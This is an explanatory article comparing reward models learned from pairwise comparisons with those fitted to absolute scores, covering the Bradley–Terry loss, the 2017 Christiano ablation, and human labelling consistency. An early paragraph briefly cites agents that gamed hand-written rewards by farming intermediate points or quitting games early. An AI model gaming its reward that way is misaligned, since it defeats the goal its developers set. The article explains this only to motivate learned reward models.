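# Learning Rewards from Comparisons or from Absolute Scores: Which Works Better on Which Tasks

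## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons or from absolute scores?

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that gives a number to a piece of behaviour, where a higher number means better behaviour. The behaviour might be two seconds of a simulated robot walking, a stretch of a video game or a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train AI systems to get high numbers from the reward model, or use the numbers to pick the best of several answers.

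There are two common ways to fit a reward function. In the comparison-based (or pairwise) formulation, each training example records which of two items is better, or by how much. In the absolute-target formulation (or pointwise regression), each item has its own number, which the model learns to predict. Experiments since 2017 have found that comparisons work better on some tasks and absolute scores work better on others. This is partly because the two methods determine different things about the reward, even with unlimited data.

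### Where the reward comes from

The setting is reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines as learning behaviour from rewarded interaction with an environment. An agent (a program that acts) repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

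Reinforcement learning needs a reward function. In a video game the score will often do, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for a robot that helps around the house, and a poorly written one can encourage the wrong behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A reward model replaces the hand-written function. People judge samples of behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the policy trains on the network's output. This can work with little human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Their raters watched pairs of short clips, called segments, each one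 to two seconds long.

The setup is simpler for language models, where the prompt is the context, the whole answer counts as one action, and the reward model assigns that answer one number.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its data, and training changes the model's parameters to bring it down. For absolute targets the usual choice is squared error. If r is the predicted reward of an item and y is the target number, then

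loss = (r − y)²

averaged over all items. The target can be a person's rating, but it can also be a verifier's score or the true score in a game. When the item is a segment, r is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit ratings from 1 to 10 in this way on segments of up to 50 steps, so a 50-step segment with a rating of 10 calls for an average reward of 0.2 per step.

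A choice between two items is not a number, so comparisons need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo used it for chess players in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways to arrive at it, and one of the shortest starts from odds. Suppose people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at odds of 2 to 1. The model assumes that odds multiply along such a chain, so people prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Now pick any item as a reference, O, and define the reward of every other item as the logarithm of its odds against O. The log-odds of A against B, plus the log-odds of B against O, must equal the log-odds of A against O. Therefore

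log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B)

and, solving for the probability,

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. The choice of O was arbitrary, because a different reference item would shift every reward by the same amount and leave every probability unchanged.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another, more psychological route to the model. Each time a person looks at an item, they perceive its true value plus some random noise, and they pick whichever item seems better at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed noise gives the rival Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits in practice.

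The assumption about odds can be false. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of rewards reproduces their choices. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only nine free numbers to describe them.

To fit the rewards, one looks for those that make the observed choices most probable. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice:

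loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, a form of cross-entropy. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two segments equally good, in which case each segment got a target probability of 0.5, and discarded pairs that a rater could not compare.

Suppose a model predicts rewards of 2 and 1 for two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1) = 0.731. The comparison loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 (with natural logarithms) if the person chooses A, and 1.313 if the person chooses B. If a rater has also given A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the squared errors are 1 and 0, so the mean squared-error loss is 0.5.

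Adding 5 to both predictions makes them 7 and 6. The gap is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and the comparison loss is still 0.313. The squared errors become 16 and 25, which raises their mean from 0.5 to 20.5.

### What each loss can pin down

For language models, this freedom is larger than a single constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant for every prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged, because both answers in a pair share the prompt. The missing zero is harmless when choosing among answers to one prompt, since this offset doesn't change which answer is best.

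The arbitrary zero causes problems when someone compares rewards across prompts or models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking, for example, the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. In the example above, the rewards 2 and 1 sum to 3 and incur the penalty, while 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap and incur none. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a similar centring term for the same purpose. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that a shift in the reward keeps the order of the answers but can make policy training unstable. The common fix is to subtract the mean of each batch and divide by its standard deviation. An arbitrary zero also makes it hard to set a pass mark,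 which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises in Bradley–Terry scores generally.

A comparison cancels any offset that the two items share. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, train on ordinary pairs, which are two images for one prompt, and add pairs of one image with two different prompts to help the model recognize what is in the picture. Because a prompt's offset does not cancel in the added pairs, it follows algebraically that the mixture has a side effect of fixing the zeros of different prompts relative to each other wherever a chain of pairs connects them.

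In robotics and games, a constant c added to the reward at every step cancels out of a comparison only if the two segments are equally long. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that one can recover the reward of every possible transition, including its zero point, from unlimited noisy comparisons between segments of every length, including the empty segment, if the exact form of the noise is known. Comparisons between segments of one fixed length cannot determine c.

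Errors in people's choices help determine the scale of the rewards, though not their zero. If people choose A over B 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap at log 9, or 2.20. If they choose A every time, no finite gap is large enough, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.127 at a gap of 2, and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Fang and colleagues give the classical condition for a finite fit when every item has its own free reward: however one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. A neural network does not have a free parameter for each item, but once it ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten still lowers the loss.

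Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. If the form of the noise is known, the error rate shows how far apart two items are in reward, because mistakes are more common when the rewards are close. Error-free comparisons show only the order, which may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose one action always leads to outcome B, and another leads to A or C with equal chances. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the second action is better, because its expected reward is 1.5 and the first action's is 1. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, the order is the same but the first action is better.

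The catch is the phrase "of a known form". Real people do not err according to a formula, and synthetic labels, which a program computes from a known true reward, often contain no errors at all. In those cases the scale has to come from somewhere other than the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used three devices that bear on it:

- They penalised large weights in the network, and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.
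- They normalised the rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before the policy saw them.
- They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

The assumed error rate makes the gaps between fitted rewards larger. When people choose A 90% of the time, the gap is log 17, or 2.83, compared with 2.20 in the plain model. If every label is correct, the gap can still grow without limit, because a larger gap always lowers the loss, though towards a floor of 0.051 instead of zero. In that case, only the weight penalty and the normalisation keep the rewards bounded.

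Squared error against absolute targets has none of these difficulties. It fixes both the zero and the scale, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on pointwise data can be combined without adjustment. But the model takes its zero and scale from the targets, which may not use the original units. Metz and colleagues simulate ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, numbered 1 to 10. A model that fits these ratings perfectly predicts returns on the rating scale rather than in the original units. A target for a whole run also doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the steps. Skalse and colleagues show that even with exact returns, reward can move between earlier and later steps as long as every complete run keeps its total.

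### Label, loss and scoring form

People often use "pairwise" and "pointwise" without distinguishing three separate choices: how the human gave feedback, which loss the developer used, and what the finished model takes as input.

A human label can be a rating, a choice between answers, or another kind of judgment. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and choices for the same answers. Annotators first rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

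The training loss doesn't have to match the kind of label collected. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe pairing as "an algorithmic choice". Their examples include one project that turned GPT-4's numerical ratings into preference pairs and another that did the same with values from a search procedure. Metz and colleagues turn demonstrations into comparisons by treating an expert's behaviour as preferred to random behaviour, though no person compared the two.

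Converting ratings to comparisons loses information. Ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same pair as ratings of 5 and 4, with no record of the size of the gap, and two answers that both get a 3 produce no pair at all. Wang and colleagues report that in early experiments such converted ratings trained Bradley–Terry models comparatively poorly. They guess that annotators who rate answers one by one are not thinking about the comparison, so their ratings miss small but real preferences. An experiment that compares training on ratings with squared error to training on human choices with a Bradley–Terry loss changes both the label and the loss, so either could explain a difference in the results.

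The word "pairwise" is most misleading when applied to the finished model, because a Bradley–Terry reward model usually scores one item alone. During training, it scores the chosen and rejected answers separately and subtracts one score from the other. After training, the subtraction is no longer necessary. For example, the image model of Su and colleagues learns from pairs, then gives a single image and its prompt one number, which is used to pick the best of n images or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The conventional models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) consist of a language model plus a layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The helpfulness-only regression model of Wang and colleagues has essentially the same structure, so they were able to use it as the starting point for training some of their Bradley–Terry models.

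Some models need two items as input. Wang and colleagues trained one, the pairwise justifier, that reads a prompt with two answers, writes a comparison and then states which answer is better. Such a model can express a cyclic preference (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no single-number score can. It is also awkward for picking the best of many answers, because 16 answers need only 16 scores from a single-item model but form 120 pairs.

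### Forms in between

Difference regression sits closest to the middle. It needs a number for each item, as pointwise regression does, but it fits the gap between two items from the same context:

loss = ((r(A) − r(B)) − (y(A) − y(B)))²

In the worked example, the predicted gap is 1 and the gap between the ratings is 2, so the loss is 1, and it stays at 1 after adding 5 to both predictions. The loss fixes the scale of the predictions because it penalizes a gap that is too large as much as one that is too small, but it leaves the zero point for each prompt undetermined. Lee and colleagues point out that, with several answers per prompt, subtracting the prompt's mean prediction error from each error and squaring the results gives the same loss as going through all the pairs, up to a constant factor. Difference regression is therefore ordinary regression that ignores any error shared by all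 the answers to a prompt. Lee and colleagues also prove error bounds that show when ignoring this shared error helps.

Other losses use both the choice and how strong the preference is. If m is 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better, the margin version of the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts m from the gap inside the logistic function. The scaled version, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole loss by m. For a gap of 1 and a "much better" label, the plain loss is 0.313, the margin loss is 2.127 and the scaled loss is 0.940. With this label, the margin version strongly favors a gap of at least about 3, while the scaled version has the same effect as counting the pair three times. Neither version limits the gap, so error-free labels still don't fix the scale of the rewards.

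Models with ordered rating classes also fall between comparisons and absolute scores. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes one answer and outputs a probability for each rating on a finite scale. Training on pairs raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. The finite scale keeps the scores bounded, but the pairs alone don't determine which ratings count as good. An optional training step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the scale to levels of quality.

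| Form | Label it needs | Zero point | Scale | Scores one item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise regression | A number for each item | Fixed by the targets | Fixed by the targets | Yes |
| Difference regression | A number for each item | Free in each context | Fixed by the targets | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry | A choice | Free in each context | Fixed only by errors of a known form | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry with margin or scaling | A choice and its strength | Free in each context | Open if labels are error-free | Yes |
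| Ordered rating classes | A choice, optionally with a quality level | Anchored by quality levels, if present | Bounded by the list of ratings | Yes |
| Pairwise justifier | A choice with written reasons | None, as it gives no score | None | No |

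## What did the first deep reinforcement learning test find?

The first direct test of comparisons and absolute scores in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn both the reward and the policy, was a side experiment in a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Their system learned from comparisons, and they ran six ablations, experiments that each changed one part of the system to see whether it mattered. Five kept the comparisons and changed something else, such as how the system picked pairs for labelling. In the sixth, called "target", an oracle (a program with access to the task's true reward) supplied the total true reward of each segment, and they fitted the reward model to those totals by squared error.

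Comparisons did much better than absolute scores on simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, the two methods gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. The paper discusses these results in one paragraph.

### How the test worked

The comparisons, like the scores, came from an oracle that used the true reward, so no human judged any clips. The oracle picked the clip with the higher total reward and declared a tie if the totals were equal. Ties were fairly common in Atari, where a clip of under two seconds often contains no points, but they never made up a large majority of the data.

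The policy and the reward model trained at the same time. The policy produced behaviour, the system chose segments of it for labelling, and the reward model kept updating as labels came in. The researchers measured downstream performance by plotting the true reward the policy earned during training. They did not report how closely each reward model matched the true reward.

There were eight robotics tasks, all in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a legged robot walk. The seven Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The two groups of tasks had quite different set-ups:

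| | Simulated robotics | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Policy algorithm | Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) | Advantage actor-critic (A2C) |
| Synthetic labels per run | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs averaged | 5 | 3 (2 for the target curve on BeamRider) |
| Segment length | 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps | 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers reading screen images, then a layer of 64 units |
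| True reward at each step | Not clipped | Clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Standard deviation of predicted rewards after normalisation | 1 | 0.05 |

TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. A2C trains a second network to estimate future reward and uses those estimates to judge the policy's actions.

The researchers removed hints about the goal that didn't come from the reward, a choice that matters more for this contrast than it might seem. A robotics task, for example, normally ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a hint even if it never receives a reward. The researchers replaced these early endings with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agents and blacked out the score on the screen. As a result, no policy could change the length of its run.

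Because all runs were equally long, the zero point of the reward did not matter. Comparisons leave a per-step constant undetermined, but that constant added the same amount to every policy's return and so did not affect which policy was best. The paper also mentions no exception for the target variant when it describes normalising predicted rewards, a step that discards any zero point and scale learned from the totals. The test therefore did not measure any benefit of absolute scores in fixing the zero point or scale.

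### What the results show

On robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues write that predicting comparisons "worked much better" than predicting scores. They don't say how much better, but their main experiments allow a rough inference about the cause. With 700 comparison labels, policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. The variant that predicted scores did much worse, so it must have fallen well short of training on the true reward. Yet a model that perfectly fitted the oracle's total reward for every possible segment would have come close to reproducing the true reward. The most likely explanation is that the model fitted the totals poorly, either because 700 were too few or because training with squared error used them poorly.

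Policies trained with 1,400 comparison labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. The conference version of their paper adds two other possible explanations, small changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions used in training. One peer reviewer found the result hard to accept, since the comparisons contain only part of the information in the true reward, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. If a learned reward can work better than the true one, some of the advantage of comparisons over totals might also come from a reward that is easier to learn from rather than more accurate. Curves of downstream performance can't separate these two causes.

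The Atari result is less clear. The paper says comparisons and targets performed "significantly different[ly]", but it reports no statistical test, so the phrase only means that the learning curves were visibly apart. Those curves are the only evidence, and each averages at most three runs, which is very few for judging a difference on any single game. The paper has no table of scores, and its text does not name the games on which each formulation did better.

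Christiano and colleagues reported that neither comparisons nor absolute scores consistently outperformed the other in the games. Someone who summarized the paper online in 2024 concluded instead that comparisons almost always gave better results, with Breakout as the only exception. The researchers' account is probably more reliable, since they had the underlying data.

Some of the games were unlikely to reveal a difference between the two formulations anyway. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) list approximate scores from the 2017 system next to those of their own agents. Their agents also learned from synthetic comparisons but used a different policy algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

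| Game | 2017 system, 5,500 labels | 2017 system, 3,300 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 7,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

The best possible score in Pong is 21, and training on comparisons already reached 20, so training on absolute scores could not do much better. In Enduro, the 2017 agent scored about 0 with comparisons because it rarely passed another car by random exploration, so training on absolute scores could hardly do worse.

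Switching the algorithm from A2C to DQN cut the BeamRider score by more than half, raised the Breakout score fivefold at the larger label count, and turned Enduro from a complete failure into a success. Ibarz and colleagues also used a single reward model instead of an ensemble and picked segments at random. Neither paper includes a run of the target variant with DQN. Given changes this large, the winner on a particular game in 2017 may well have depended on A2C.

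### Why the scale of the rewards matters

Christiano and colleagues think absolute scores did badly in robotics because the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the regression harder. Predicting only which segment is preferred reduces this difficulty. They call this the likely reason but did not test it.

Suppose three segments, A, B and C, have true totals of 1, 3 and 30. A and B might be clips of a robot shuffling, and C a clip of it running. An untrained model that predicts 0 for all three has squared errors of 1, 9 and 900, so C alone accounts for 99% of the loss. Training will mostly raise the model's prediction for C, even if its predictions for A and B get worse. With the comparison loss, each of the three pairs starts with a loss of 0.693, so the pair A and B counts as much as either pair that includes C.

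The imbalance persists later in training. For example, two models could both be nearly right. Model 1 predicts A and B exactly but predicts 27 for C, an error of 10%. Model 2 predicts C exactly but reverses A and B.

| | A | B | C | Mean squared error | Mean Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True totals | 1 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 3.00 | 0.042 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 2.67 | 0.709 |

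Model 2 has the lower squared error, although it would reward the policy for the worse kind of shuffling. Early in training, when the robot can't run yet, the policy needs a reward that distinguishes the better kind of shuffling from the worse. Model 1 has a much lower comparison loss, equal to that of the true totals to three decimals, because a gap of 24 or more between C and the others makes the loss on those comparisons negligible.

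The 2017 system also limited how much a single pair could add to the comparison loss. It treated 10% of answers as random, so the predicted probability of any choice was at least 5%, and one pair could add at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The squared error of one badly predicted segment has no such limit.

"The scale of rewards varies" could mean that it varies within one task, as in the example, or between tasks, and the paper does not distinguish the two. If typical totals are around 1 in one task and 1,000 in another, the same network and learning rate are unlikely to suit both. Dividing each task's totals by their standard deviation would solve that problem, but it would not help with variation within a task, because C would still be ten times as large as B. The scale can also drift over time, since a policy that improves keeps producing larger totals than those the model has already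 fitted. The paper describes no rescaling of the targets. If variation between tasks was the main problem, dividing by the standard deviation might have closed much of the gap.

Ignoring size also has a drawback. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The model can learn the difference only from comparisons with a reward in between, such as 50, which is preferred to 11 but not to 100. They suspect this hurt their agents in Seaquest, because the comparisons did not show how many more points the game gives for surfacing with a full load of divers than for shooting enemies.

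Near-ties cause the opposite problem. Comparison labels are just as definite for segments with totals of 29 and 30 as for segments with totals of 1 and 30, whereas squared error barely penalizes a mistake of 1. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point, and one is still labeled better. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues failed to predict many of these labels, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. It still learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well.

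Although a comparison doesn't record the size of a reward, comparisons won in robotics, where size matters, partly because each one was between sums over many steps. Suppose a robot earns 0 per step for standing still, 1 for walking and 30 for leaping. A segment with one leap and 14 steps of standing still totals 30, so it beats a segment of 15 walking steps, which totals 15. If standing still is worth nothing, that choice shows that a leap is worth more than 15 walking steps. Enough choices between mixed segments can narrow down the relative sizes quite well. With single steps, the oracle could only have ranked leaping above walking above standing. This fits another ablation, in which the researchers cut the robotics segments to a single step. Performance changed a lot, and they estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

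### Why clipping changes the picture in Atari

The researchers clipped the reward at each step in the Atari games to between −1 and 1, as was already common practice. Without clipping, the problem with C might have been worse there, because Atari games award anything from one point to thousands at a time. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech list clipping among the standard tricks for training a DQN, used to control the range of the rewards and of the value estimates built on them. Clipping was meant for training policies, but it also makes totals easier for a reward model to predict.

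Game scores are whole numbers, so clipping turns every gain into 1 and every loss into −1, and leaves 0 unchanged. The total for a 25-step segment becomes the number of steps with a gain minus the number with a loss, which lies between −25 and 25. A single event can no longer dominate the squared error. Christiano and colleagues say clipping avoided the difficulties they saw in robotics, which would explain why absolute scores were competitive in the games.

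Clipping wouldn't work in robotics. Suppose the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed, and the robot can shuffle at 1, walk at 3 or run at 30. After clipping, all three earn 1 per step, so training wouldn't favor running over shuffling. Clipping also loses information in the games, where a 10-point target and a 500-point target both become a 1, but an agent that scores as often as possible will often do well there.

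Less drastic ways to handle large totals include taking a logarithm or using a loss that grows more slowly than the square for big errors. The 2017 paper tried neither, so its robotics result is evidence against using squared error on raw totals, but may not apply to absolute targets in general.

### Which differences the test leaves mixed together

The labels contained no mistakes, so the test compared only the two loss functions. It did not measure whether people are better at comparing or at scoring, even though the researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

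The two sides also got different amounts of information. The totals of 700 segments are enough to work out the winner of all 244,650 possible pairs, but 700 choices don't reveal any segment's total. This makes the robotics result more striking, because the side trained on totals lost despite having richer labels. But it is not certain how many segments each side had. Seven hundred comparisons involve up to 1,400 segments, and the paper does not specify whether one label in the target variant was the total of one segment or the totals of both segments in a pair.

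The rest of the system was also built around comparisons. In its standard form, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept for labeling those on which three reward models disagreed most about the winner. For totals, disagreement about the total would be a more natural criterion, but the paper does not mention switching to it. It is unclear how much this mattered, since the original rule made results worse on some tasks even with comparisons.

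A more basic problem is that the target variant changed two things at once, replacing pairs with single segments and a choice with a squared numerical error. Difference regression would have kept the pairs and made only the second change. In the example, the gaps are 2, 27 and 29, and their squares are 4, 729 and 841, so the pair A and B would make up about 0.3% of an untrained model's loss, even less than the 1.1% that A and B contribute in ordinary regression. If the researchers' explanation is right, difference regression should have struggled in robotics too, and the benefit came from having to predict only a winner, not from using pairs.

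The contrast between robotics and Atari doesn't isolate the effect of clipping either, because at least four other things differed: the policy algorithm, the number of labels, the type of network and the tasks themselves. Atari had nearly eight times as many labels, for instance, which might have let a regression model catch up even without clipping. Training on unclipped game scores, or on robotics totals squeezed into a narrower range, would have tested the clipping explanation directly, but the paper includes neither experiment.

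## Do people give better information by comparing or by scoring?

The 2017 test used error-free labels. When people do the labeling, comparisons tend to be more consistent than scores, though often not by much. A score can carry more information than a comparison, especially when one item is clearly better. Which works better therefore depends on how noisy the scores are, how far apart the items are and how long each answer takes.

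### Consistency

A rater who scores items has to hold a private scale in working memory, where it can shift over time. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite this as one reason why comparisons vary less than scores. Raters also use the same scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid both problems because they don't require a scale.

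Scores seem to give at least as much information as comparisons, because two scores also show which item the rater scored higher. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly gave each one either the comparing or the scoring version. They then turned the scores into choices by checking which of a worker's answers to consecutive questions was higher.

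| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
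| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The researchers conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. But in five tasks the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because an earlier version of the work reported larger advantages for comparing in six of the tasks. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reported an advantage of 29 points for city distances, compared with 3 in the later paper.

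In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed more when they compared Chinese paintings than when they rated them. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and compared pairs of them on the same qualities. The similarity of the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but only 50 ratings, which could have explained the difference. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

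Some of the benefit may come from seeing two items together, however the rater then judges them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

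| Language pair | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Simply choosing between two translations was barely more consistent than judging one at a time. Consistency improved most when translators saw both versions but still marked every error, which gave each translation its own score. They were also much more likely to mark the same error the same way in both translations. For Chinese to English, the share of shared errors marked consistently rose from 27% to 68%.

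People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

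### What scores add

Comparisons put items in order but don't place them on a consistent scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the ratings that experts closely agreed on as fixed points, and used comparisons to order the other paintings. They tried two ways of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 on average with the fixed points and by 0.282 without them.

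Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a more fundamental case for numerical feedback in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of its answers on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the model a developer would prefer.

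How often people choose the worse response could in principle show how much worse it is. But people would notice both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time, so their choices would be nearly unanimous in both cases. Preference datasets also usually have only one label per pair.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labelers said each one took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Part of that gain could come from units, since only the first model was trained on amounts of money. The question also measures the difference in value between two answers rather than the value of each, so the result supports recording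 how strong a preference is but provides little evidence about scoring answers one by one.

### How much information one label carries

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. With many independent labels, the smallest achievable error variance is about 1 divided by their total information.

Let Δ be the difference in reward between A and B, and let p = σ(Δ) be the Bradley–Terry probability that a person chooses A. The derivative of the log-probability of the observed choice with respect to Δ is 1 − p if the person chooses A and −p if the person chooses B. The Fisher information is the average of its square:

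p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When the items are equally good, p is 0.5 and one comparison carries 1/4.

Suppose a person scores both items, and each score equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². The difference between the scores has variance 2s², so together they provide 1/(2s²) of Fisher information about Δ. This is more than 1/4 when s is below √2, or about 1.41, in the units of the Bradley–Terry rewards.

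A comparison becomes less informative as the gap grows:

| People choosing the better item | Reward gap | Information in one comparison | Two scores carry more if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.197 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.36 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 7.11 |

When 99% of people prefer the same item, it takes about 25 comparisons to match the information from one comparison of equally good items, because people's choices would be much the same whether the gap were 4 or 6. Scores keep their information at any gap, unless the scale runs out of room and two excellent answers both get the top mark. The size of a large gap matters in trade-offs like the medical example, but not much to someone who only wants the better of two answers.

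When two options are nearly equal in value, recording only the winner loses little information. If people could report the values they perceive, including the Gumbel noise assumed in one derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, the error in each score, s, would be 1.28. The information from two scores would then be about 0.30, compared with 0.25 from one choice. This advantage would disappear if s rose by only a tenth, to 1.41, and people could easily add that much error by using their own scales inconsistently.

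How much information scores give therefore depends on whether the same person scores both items. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and raters also differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 1.2. If one person scores both items, the leniency cancels out and the two scores give 0.5 units of information, twice as much as a comparison. If different people score them, s² is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, and the scores give only 0.205 units, less than the comparison's 0.25. Having one person score all the answers to a prompt removes much of the case against scores, as long as that person's scale doesn't drift from one answer to the next.

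### Labeling time

Suppose a comparison takes T seconds and a score takes t seconds. Near equality, comparing yields 1/(4T) of information per second, and scoring two items yields 1/(4s²t). Scoring is then more efficient if

s² < T/t.

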